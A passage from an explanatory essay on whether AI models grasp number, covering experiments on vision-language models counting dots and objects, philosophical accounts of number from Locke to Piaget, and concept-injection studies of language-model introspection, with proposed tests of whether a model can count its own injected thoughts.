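| Grok 4.20 | 3 | 74% | 22% |

Some of these limits are very uncertain. For Grok 4.20, the data fit any limit from 3 to 20, and it did better on the dot pictures overall than several models listed above it. Jia and colleagues report that every model was almost always right with up to four dots, which is about as many as people can recognize at a glance without counting.

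Accuracy falls steeply as photographs become more crowded. For the three models with complete results, it was as follows:

| Objects in the photo | 8–15 | 16–25 | 26–40 | 41–60 | 61–80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 60% | 28% | 15% | 10% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 43% | 23% | 18% | 10% | 10% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 40% | 10% | 5% | 3% | 3% |

Even the strongest models were right only about 20% of the time with 61 to 80 objects.

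The comparison between models isn't quite fair because some of them do hidden reasoning before they answer. Gemini 3.7 Flash typically produced 480 tokens of it for a picture, and over 3,000 when there were 150 dots, while the two Qwen models produced none. Without hidden reasoning, GPT-5 mini's limit fell from seven dots to two. Reasoning can help with dots, unlike with rows of a's, perhaps because each dot has a different position that a model can write down.

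Reasoning also seems to help with rough estimates. In *Quantification and Object Perception in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025), Montero, Moskvina and colleagues showed 240 people and five models pictures of 100 squares and circles and asked what share were squares. The two reasoning models came closer to the people's estimates than the other three did.

### Where the number gets lost

Pang, Hou and colleagues (2026) built a very small model to find out why models miscount objects in pictures (*Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models*). It learned to count up to 99 characters in a text and up to 49 black stones, mixed with white ones, in a picture of a Go board. They then showed it pictures with more than 49 black stones.

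The small model was right every time up to 49 stones and never from 50 on, although it still counted characters perfectly up to 99. On boards with 50 or more stones, it often answered 49, 5 or 6, or gave no answer. A child who has learned the cardinality principle doesn't have this limit. The model had all the numerals it needed, but it had learned only which ones go with which boards.

The model had registered the stones. Pang and colleagues fitted a probe that detects whether there is a black stone at a given point on the board. Adding up its results over the whole board gave the right number, even for 120 stones. They call this sum the model's hidden number. But the researchers did the adding, so the result shows only that the information about each stone survived. It doesn't show that anything in the network represented 120.

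A comparison task gives better evidence of that. Pang and colleagues asked the model whether a board had as many black stones as a text had characters. After training on this task with up to 49 stones, it was still right more than 70% of the time with 50 to 99, where guessing would give 50%. So it could often match 75 stones with 75 characters even though it couldn't answer "75". But a rough sense of amount could also produce such a score, so the model may not have been matching them exactly, one to one.

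They found that counting stones and counting characters mostly depended on different parts of the network, and concluded that such models learn two separate kinds of number, one for pictures and one for text, with no reliable connection between them. They then tested a large model, Qwen3-VL-32B, on small boards with up to 20 stones. It did well up to about five stones, but its accuracy then dropped quickly and was close to zero at 15. Its wrong answers for stones varied widely, while its wrong answers for characters were often off by exactly one. A probe again detected the stones almost without error.

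Pang and colleagues infer that more training data won't solve the problem. Their evidence is thin because they studied only one tiny model and one large one. The large one also did better in Jia and colleagues' tests, where it counted correctly in 60% of the photographs with eight to 15 objects. Gemini's limit of 150 dots suggests that some way of training closes much of the gap, though outsiders can't check how Google did it.

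Networks may respond to quantity even if nobody trains them to count. Jia and colleagues cite several reports of this, including a 2019 paper in which Nasr, Viswanathan and Nieder found units that act as number detectors in a network designed to recognize objects. Testolin and colleagues describe small networks that acquired a rudimentary sense of number by learning to reconstruct images. Such units might give a network something like the approximate number sense, but they don't amount to a concept of three. A unit that responds most strongly to three dots has no link to the next number or to the word "three", and researchers need careful controls to show that it isn't responding to the dots' total area or outline. The models that failed with one or two butterflies are a reminder that a network can be sensitive to quantity and still answer wrongly.

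### From miscounting to not understanding

These models can't count reliably, but that doesn't show that they don't understand numbers. People also lose their place in long rows, and somebody who counts 296 chairs when there are 297 may understand both numbers perfectly. The experiments above locate several kinds of failure, none of which is a failure to understand what a total is. Tokens hide the letters of "strawberry", identical a's make it hard to keep one's place, and a late step can replace a correct total with a wrong one.

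The clearest example of a more revealing mistake would be to count correctly and then give a different total, as a child who lacks the cardinality principle might. Jia and colleagues looked for mistakes of this sort by giving the models a way to point. A model could specify a point in the picture, and a simple program would draw a numbered tag there and show the model the result. The program numbered the tags but could not find objects. Because the researchers knew where every object was, they could see which ones the model had missed or tagged twice.

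Letting the models point at objects seldom improved their answers. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's counting limit rose from seven dots to 20, but GPT-5 mini got worse because its tags landed on only about a fifth of the objects. In crowded photographs, the models that could point well missed many objects but rarely tagged one twice, a pattern also seen in children's counting errors.

The tags help show whether a model treats the last number as the total. Qwen3-VL-8B's answer matched the number of tags 95% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5's 51%, and Grok 4.5's 37%. However, the instructions told the models not to count misplaced tags, and in 83% of the cases where the two numbers differed, the answer was closer to the truth than the number of tags. Most of these models were therefore correcting a bad count rather than failing to treat the last number as the total, and correcting a count requires some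 idea of what it was for.

Flash-Lite comes closest to making the revealing mistake. After Flash-Lite had placed its tags, the program asked whether any object was still untagged. The model then gave a total higher than the number of tags in 13% of cases, compared with 6% when the program didn't ask. Only 17% of those higher totals were right. The model apparently replaced its count with a guess instead of looking at the picture again.

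Perfect agreement between a model's tags and its total can also be misleading. In another experiment, the researchers removed one correctly placed tag, renumbered the rest and returned the picture without mentioning the change. Qwen3-VL-8B always gave the number of tags it could see, but it seldom tagged the object that had lost its tag. It resembles the child who repeats the last word of a bad count, or the shepherd's apprentice who can't deal with an extra pebble. Gemini 3.7 Flash put the tag back 84% of the time. But when it could place only one tag at a time, it left 68% of the dots untagged and still got 85% of the totals right, so it must also have a way of finding the number that doesn't depend on the tags.

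Somebody who understands counting also knows that it doesn't matter where one starts. Jia and colleagues had models tag the same dots from top to bottom and from bottom to top:

| Model | Same total when repeating one order | Same total in opposite orders |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 87% | 86% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 65% | 44% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 65% | 13% |

Part of the difference arises because the models are worse at working backwards. When the researchers instead turned the picture upside down, Flash-Lite's two totals agreed 56% of the time and Qwen3-VL-8B's 30%. The models may skip different dots when they start from different ends, as a tired person might, so these figures don't show that they take the number of dots to depend on the order of counting. A more informative test would be to show a model its two totals and ask whether both can be right.

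A third pattern is a failure to go on to the next number. Pang and colleagues' small model clearly fails in this way, but nobody would have claimed that it understood numbers. Qwen 2.5 32B fails this way at 11 when it has to answer at once, but not when it enumerates. Gemini 3.7 Flash also sometimes counts and sometimes estimates. When Jia and colleagues asked it to work step by step on pictures of at least 80 dots, it wrote out a row-by-row tally in six of 30 replies, and all six were right. In the other 24, it estimated the number in each region and added up the estimates, which gave the right total eight times. A model that can count but often doesn't has a different defect from one that can't, and a single accuracy score doesn't distinguish the two.

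All but the smallest current models almost always count three letters or dots correctly. A sceptic who cites mistakes in counting 300 a's must therefore explain why they matter for three. The best explanation is that a child who is a three-knower also gets three right, and what she lacks shows up only with larger numbers. This argument works against Qwen3-VL-8B, which copies the number on the last tag and rarely detects a missing one. It works much less well against Gemini 3.7 Flash, which passed the tests that separate counting from reciting, or against models that enumerate a list correctly once prompted to.

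None of these tests let the models use the easiest method, writing a one-line program to count the items. Testolin and colleagues warn that a system could find the right number this way without understanding counting. But people also count with pencil marks and clickers, and a person who uses a clicker well has to know when a count would help, what to click for, and what to do after clicking twice for one guest. A fair test with tools would leave those decisions to the model, for instance by asking it whether there are enough chairs for the guests without telling it to count.

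## Noticing and counting one's own thoughts

People can count their own thoughts, which nobody else can see, as well as chairs and guests. Someone may notice that she has thought about lunch three times since breakfast. When Yudkowsky asked at what point an AI would understand a number, the last case he gave was an AI counting its own thoughts.

He didn't answer it. An AI that can count its thoughts may have only a special routine for doing so. It would be better evidence of understanding if an AI learned the concept of three from pegs and balls and later applied it to its own thoughts without being prepared to. This is conceivable in Yudkowsky's design, where a thought is a temporary structure of concepts, typically something like a silent sentence. An AI that remembered three such sentences could pair them with three remembered cups, just as it pairs spoons with cups.

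### Number and inner experience

John Locke wrote in *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1690) that everything we perceive and every thought we have comes with the idea of one, so number applies to "men, angels, actions, thoughts", and anything else that exists or can be imagined.

Frege quoted Locke's remark in *The Foundations of Arithmetic* when he argued that number isn't a property of physical things like colour is. If people got the idea of three from the look of apples, it would be surprising that they could apply it to ideas and events without changing its meaning. Nobody literally calls a concept salty, but three concepts are three in exactly the same sense as three apples. Frege also asked how anyone learns the number of figures of the syllogism, the basic patterns of argument in Aristotle's logic. Aristotle recognized three, but people can see only the signs for them on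 paper.

Others went further and held that number itself comes from inner experience. From 1907 on, the Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer traced it to the experience of one moment giving way to another. Suppose someone hears a knock and then a second one. She still remembers the first, so she has both in mind, one past and one present. If she ignores everything particular about them, she is left with the bare form of one thing and then another, which is two. When she hears a third knock, the earlier pair as a whole becomes the remembered part of a new pair, which gives her three. She can repeat this step as often as she likes, so Brouwer gets the successor of every number from the same experience.

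The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget thought that children acquire the concept of number by reflecting on what they do. He told a story about a friend, later a mathematician, who as a small boy counted ten pebbles in a row. The boy counted them again from the other end, then arranged them in a circle and counted once more, and was delighted to get ten each time. Piaget argued that the boy had learned this from his own acts of arranging and counting, not from the pebbles, which had no order until he gave them one.

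Ernst von Glasersfeld, a psychologist who built on Piaget's work, proposed in 1981 that even the idea of one item comes from attending to something and then letting go of it, and that number comes from reflecting on a series of such acts. He and his colleagues described how children at first count only things they can see, and later count hidden things, their own pointing movements, or the number words they say. A child who works out 8 + 3 by saying "nine, ten, eleven" has to keep track of how many words she has said since "eight" to know when to stop. She is counting her own counting steps, as many children do in their first years at school.

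Frege would have rejected all of this as an account of what numbers are. He wrote before Brouwer, Piaget and von Glasersfeld, but earlier authors had also tried to base arithmetic on psychology, and he replied that number is no more a product of mental processes than the North Sea is. If two were an idea in somebody's mind, each person would have a different two, and every new generation of children would add more. He also warned against mistaking a description of how an idea arises for a definition.

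This is a serious objection to Brouwer, who held that numbers are mental constructions. It is a much weaker objection to Piaget, whose story about the pebbles could correctly describe how children learn even if numbers don't depend on anyone's mind.

The disagreement between Frege and Brouwer affects what an AI could show by counting its own thoughts. If Frege is right, three thoughts have no closer connection with the number three than three pebbles do, and the AI's ability to count them matters only as evidence that its concept of three is general. If Brouwer is right, a machine that never experiences one moment giving way to the next has no numbers, however well it counts. We would then have to find out whether it has experiences, and we can't do that with a counting test.

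### Is it a reasonable thing to ask?

A four-year-old who hands over three blocks has probably never counted her thoughts, but we don't conclude that she lacks the concept of three. Few adults could say how many thoughts they had in the last minute, because nothing marks where one thought ends and the next begins. Most of what goes on in a mind is also hidden from it. In Yudkowsky's example, you can remember a birthday party, but you can't remember your hippocampus storing the memory.

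Machines can also pass this test too easily. The clerk who adds rows of marks could make a pencil stroke whenever she carries a ▲, and a calculator could have a circuit that records each carry. The calculator could then correctly report that it had carried three times while adding two numbers, but this report about its own operations would give us no more reason than before to think that it understood three.

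On the other hand, a woman might be able to count apples, knocks and Tuesdays, and to state three reasons for staying at home. But if she couldn't see how there could be an answer when somebody asked how many reasons she had given, we would suspect that she had learned something narrower than the concept of three. The four-year-old is different if she needs no new lesson in counting once she understands which thoughts to count. So it doesn't matter much that the child has never counted her thoughts, but it would matter if she had to learn counting again to do it.

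An AI might also fail to count its thoughts because it can't detect them, just as a deaf person who understands numbers might not be able to tell how many times someone knocked. Counting thoughts is therefore a fair test of "three" only for an AI that can introspect to some degree, meaning that its reports about its internal states are caused by those states and are not guesses from outside.

### Injecting a thought

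Asking a language model about its thoughts isn't enough to show introspection. Its training text is full of people describing their minds, and Claude 3.5 Haiku's false claim that it carried the 1 shows how a model can repeat such descriptions. Researchers need to know what the model is representing internally before they ask.

In experiments that Anthropic first published in October 2025, Jack Lindsey solved this problem by putting a known concept into the model's activity. He calls the method concept injection in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026). To get a pattern for "dust", he recorded a Claude model's internal activity just before it answered the request "Tell me about dust" and subtracted its average activity for other words. He then told the model that he could inject "thoughts" into its mind and would do so on half of the trials. While adding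 the dust pattern to its activity, he asked whether it detected an injected thought and what the thought was about.

The yes-or-no part of the question matters because pushing the model towards the word "dust" doesn't also push it to answer "yes". If Lindsey had asked only what the model was thinking about, the pattern might have made it say "dust" without its having noticed anything. He therefore counted a trial as a success only if the model said it detected a thought before mentioning the word, named the right concept, and answered coherently.

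Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials when Lindsey used the best strength and injected the pattern about two thirds of the way through the network. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the public versions of Claude claimed to detect one. A model that was guessing would have raised some false alarms and rarely named the right word. Some versions that Anthropic had trained not to refuse requests did raise many false alarms, and models not yet trained as assistants showed no net ability to tell trials with an injection from trials without one.

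In one failed trial, after an injection of "ocean", a model denied detecting anything but added that the ocean remained calm, so the concept affected what it wrote without its noticing. In another, where the injection of "dust" was too strong, a model said that there was a speck of dust, mistaking the concept for something in the world.

In another experiment, Lindsey injected a concept such as "bread" into a model's activity while it was reading an unrelated sentence. All the models could to some extent both copy out the sentence and name the injected word, so they didn't simply mistake the injection for text. He also inserted the word "bread" into the model's response where it made no sense. The model usually said afterwards that this had been an accident. But if he had also injected the concept "bread" into its activity before that point, it accepted the word as intentional, which suggests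 that it was checking its earlier thoughts.

Lindsey himself considers this ability highly unreliable. He requires a self-report to be accurate, to depend on the state it describes, and not to come from the model reading its own output. He also requires the model to register the state as its own before reporting it. A model thinking about dust, for example, must first register that it is having that thought. He admits that he has only indirect evidence that models can do this. Counting thoughts would require it, because a model can't count its thoughts unless it treats them as items of some kind.

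### Noticing something, or noticing a thought

Other researchers soon asked whether the models were noticing thoughts at all. In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025) injected concepts into the small model Llama 3.1 8B and asked it whether it had detected a thought. After they adjusted for its general preference for "no", it seemed to be right up to 97.3% of the time. But the same injections also pushed it towards "yes" when the researchers asked whether people can breathe underwater without equipment. The push was practically the same size for both questions, at 3.19 and 3.22 on the scale the model uses to score its next word, so the injection had only made "yes" more likely.

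Lindsey had asked Opus 4.1 unrelated questions and found no such increase, so this explanation fits the small model but not the large one. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) supports Lindsey with evidence from open models, which detected injections at moderate rates with no false alarms. The models gained this ability in the training that follows the initial training on text, and no single simple bias could explain it.

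Hahami and colleagues then asked Llama questions that a general push towards "yes" couldn't help it answer. They showed it ten sentences, injected a concept into one, and asked which sentence it was. Llama was right up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. When they injected a concept into two sentences at different strengths, it picked the sentence with the stronger injection up to 83% of the time. It could do this only if they injected the concept in the early layers.

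So even a small model has some information about what researchers do to its internal activity. But it may be detecting a disturbance rather than a thought, as when a driver notices that the engine sounds odd without knowing why. Lederman and Mahowald reached a similar conclusion in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026). Lindsey found that meaningless random patterns also sometimes made Opus 4.1 report a thought, though they had to be much stronger and worked in only 9 out of 100 trials. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) summarizes the objections that models detect a change far more reliably than they identify it, and that they can't reliably distinguish a change to their internal states from a change to their input.

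Someone who only senses a disturbance can't count thoughts. She might count disturbances if they came one at a time, but if three came at once, she would notice only that something was wrong.

Evidence suggests that some models get further than this. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), researchers injected a concept into a Qwen model with 32 billion weights during the first part of a conversation, then stopped and asked the model about it. The written conversation was the same with or without the injection, so the model couldn't find the answer there. It almost always denied that anything had happened, but its middle layers showed clear signs of detection. These signs faded in the last layers, much as correct counts do in some models that give a wrong total. When the researchers first gave the model accurate information about how a model might introspect, it reported 39.9% of injections instead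 of 0.3%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points.

The model could also tell to some extent which of nine concepts the researchers had injected. Identifying the concept exactly would take log₂ 9, or about 3.17 bits of information, if all nine are equally likely. *Latent Introspection* reports between 0.52 and 1.66 bits, depending on the prompt. A bias toward answering "yes" couldn't produce this. The researchers say only that the injected pattern persists and later steps read it, and don't claim that the model has a thought about its thought.

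### Training a model to introspect

Researchers can also train this ability directly. Before training, a 7-billion-weight model from DeepSeek detected and named the injected concept in one of 240 trials. After the training in *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025), it was right 85% of the time at moderate strengths, even for concepts it hadn't met in training. In *LLM introspection training does not transfer to metacognitive modeling*, Thompson, Graziano and Ackerman taught a small model to detect every injection and name 84% of the concepts. But learning to detect injections did little to help it name the concepts, and neither skill helped it much on a task that required it to control a concept in its own activity.

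If researchers trained a model on thousands of examples in which the right answer was the number of injected thoughts, it would probably learn to give that number. We couldn't conclude that it had extended its concept of three to thoughts, because it might have learned a separate set of responses that happen to use the same words. This looks like the modern version of Yudkowsky's special routine. Training can produce the routine from examples, so nobody has to write it, but it may still do only the job it was made for.

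Larger models also show this lack of transfer. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) tested leading models on introspection and concluded that they have privileged access to their own policies, meaning their ways of choosing what to do. But a model that did well on one task didn't necessarily do well on another.

### A workspace for thoughts

Injected concepts are artificial, so it would be more useful to know which of its ordinary states a model can report. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) investigates this in several Claude models. Its main idea comes from a neuroscientific theory of consciousness. According to this theory, the brain does most of its work in separate, specialized processes, and a person can report a piece of information and reason with it only when that information enters a shared "workspace" that many of these processes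 can use.

To look for something similar in Claude, the researchers took every token the model can produce and found the pattern of activity that makes Claude more likely to say it, now or later, on average over a thousand texts. If the pattern for "soccer" is strong, Claude is ready to say "soccer" if the occasion arises, even while writing about something else. The researchers could then list the words Claude was ready to say at a given moment. Usually no more than about 25 of these patterns were active at once, and together they made up at most a tenth of the variation in Claude's activity.

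The patterns affect what the model reports. When asked to think of a sport and then name it, Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose soccer. When the researchers replaced the soccer pattern with the rugby pattern before the model answered, it said "Rugby". They also split the pattern for each concept into a small part that belonged to this workspace and a much larger remainder. Replacing the small part put the new word among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they replaced the remainder.

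They also repeated a version of Lindsey's experiment. When they injected "lightning" while the model was reading the question, the model named lightning as the injected thought. Such injections worked in most trials, well above Opus 4.1's 20%, but the task was easier. The researchers had already written the beginning of the answer, in which the model claimed to have detected a thought, so the model only had to name the thought.

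In one of their examples, they told Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying a sentence about a crooked painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", the workspace contained "nine" and, a few layers later, "seven", though the model wrote neither. In another, they told it to count silently the characters in each line of a text. At the end of a 40-character line, the workspace contained "forty" and near misses such as 39 and 41.

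When the model was asked to count to five and introspect deeply, its workspace contained the words "halfway" and "done", which appear in neither the request nor the answer. So the model was keeping track of its own counting, at least roughly. But it could have done this by using the numbers it had already written.

In these examples the model has a number in mind, which is different from counting what it has in mind. A person who thinks "three" has one thought, while a person who thinks of a lemon, a train and her sister has three thoughts but may not have the number in mind. When the researchers told Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying the same sentence, its workspace included "orange" and sometimes "lemon", but also "thoughts", "thinking" and "imagine". This comes closer to registering a thought as a thought, which is Lindsey's last requirement. But the model was told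 to concentrate on something, so these last three words may simply describe the task.

The evidence comes from the company that makes Claude, though it had some outside scrutiny. The study was inspired by a theory of the brain that the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache developed with Jean-Pierre Changeux. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), Dehaene and Naccache write that the study was still changing in May and June 2026, partly in response to their questions. The method finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, a limitation that matters for counting. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether Claude has conscious experiences.

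### "How many thoughts did you have?"

Nobody seems to have published a test in which a model must say how many thoughts it had or how many concepts researchers injected. Hahami and colleagues mention injecting several concepts at once, but only as future work. Their ten-sentence task, in which a model must say which sentence contains the injection, comes closest. A model that correctly answers "3" has used the number in its ordinal sense, to identify the third sentence. It doesn't have to count injections, because the question specifies that there is exactly one.

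Researchers could easily vary their experiment by injecting concepts into zero to five of the ten sentences and asking the model how many sentences contained an injected concept. Getting a meaningful result would take more care, for much the same reasons as in experiments with infants.

Three injections disturb the model more than one does, and Llama can sense the strength of a disturbance. It might learn to say "three" when the disturbance is large, as infants might respond to the length of an outline. Suppose that the three patterns are equally strong, with strength s, and are all added at the same point. If they are at right angles to one another, as unrelated patterns in a large network roughly are, the total strength is

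√(s² + s² + s²) = √3 × s ≈ 1.7s

Researchers would therefore have to include trials with one concept at 1.7 times the usual strength. A model that counts should still answer "one". If the injections are in separate sentences, this formula doesn't apply, but the researchers would still need to vary the strengths so that the model can't infer the number of injections from their total strength. They would also have to ask unrelated questions with numerical answers, in case injections push the model towards larger numbers in general.

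Researchers would also need to decide what counts as one thought. Adding the patterns for "dog", "cat" and "rabbit" at the same point produces a single pattern, which might be close to the one for "pets", so a model that reported one thought about pets wouldn't clearly be wrong. Adding the patterns to separate sentences avoids this problem, but if "dog" is added to three sentences, the model has had one concept three times. This could be made into a good test. A model that understood what it was counting should answer "one" if asked how many different concepts were added, and "three" if asked how many sentences contained an added concept.

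The low success rate is a bigger obstacle. If a model notices each concept 20% of the time, independently of the others, it will notice all three in 0.8% of trials (0.2³) and miss all three in about 51% (0.8³). Its answers would almost always be wrong even if it had a perfect concept of number. One way around this is to ask the model to name the concepts after it gives a number, and then compare the number with the list. A model that says "two" and then names two of the three concepts has correctly counted what it noticed. The number has to come first because a model that has already written the names can count the words on the page.

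A second way is to train the model to notice single injections, which Thompson and colleagues have shown is possible, without giving it practice in counting them. This would give the model access to the items, as glasses do for someone who can't see the spoons clearly, and leave it to apply a concept of number it already had, so it wouldn't be the special routine that Yudkowsky objected to. Since training in detection hardly carried over to naming, it may not carry over to counting either.

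Researchers could use the workspace for a more natural test. They could ask Claude to think of some fruits while copying a sentence, without telling it how many, and then ask how many it had thought of. They could compare its answer with the fruits in its workspace. If they removed one of three fruits from the workspace, the answer should fall to two. They would have to be careful when counting related words, because "orange" and "citrus" might be parts of one thought.

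Finally, researchers could mix injected thoughts with things the model sees. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) already prompts a vision-language model to name both the main object in a picture and the injected thought, if there is one. For a counting test, researchers could show the model a spoon and a cup, inject "bread", and ask how many different things it had seen or thought of altogether. If a model that had only practised counting objects in pictures reliably answered "three", and "two" without the injection, it would be hard to argue that its concept of three applied only to pictures.
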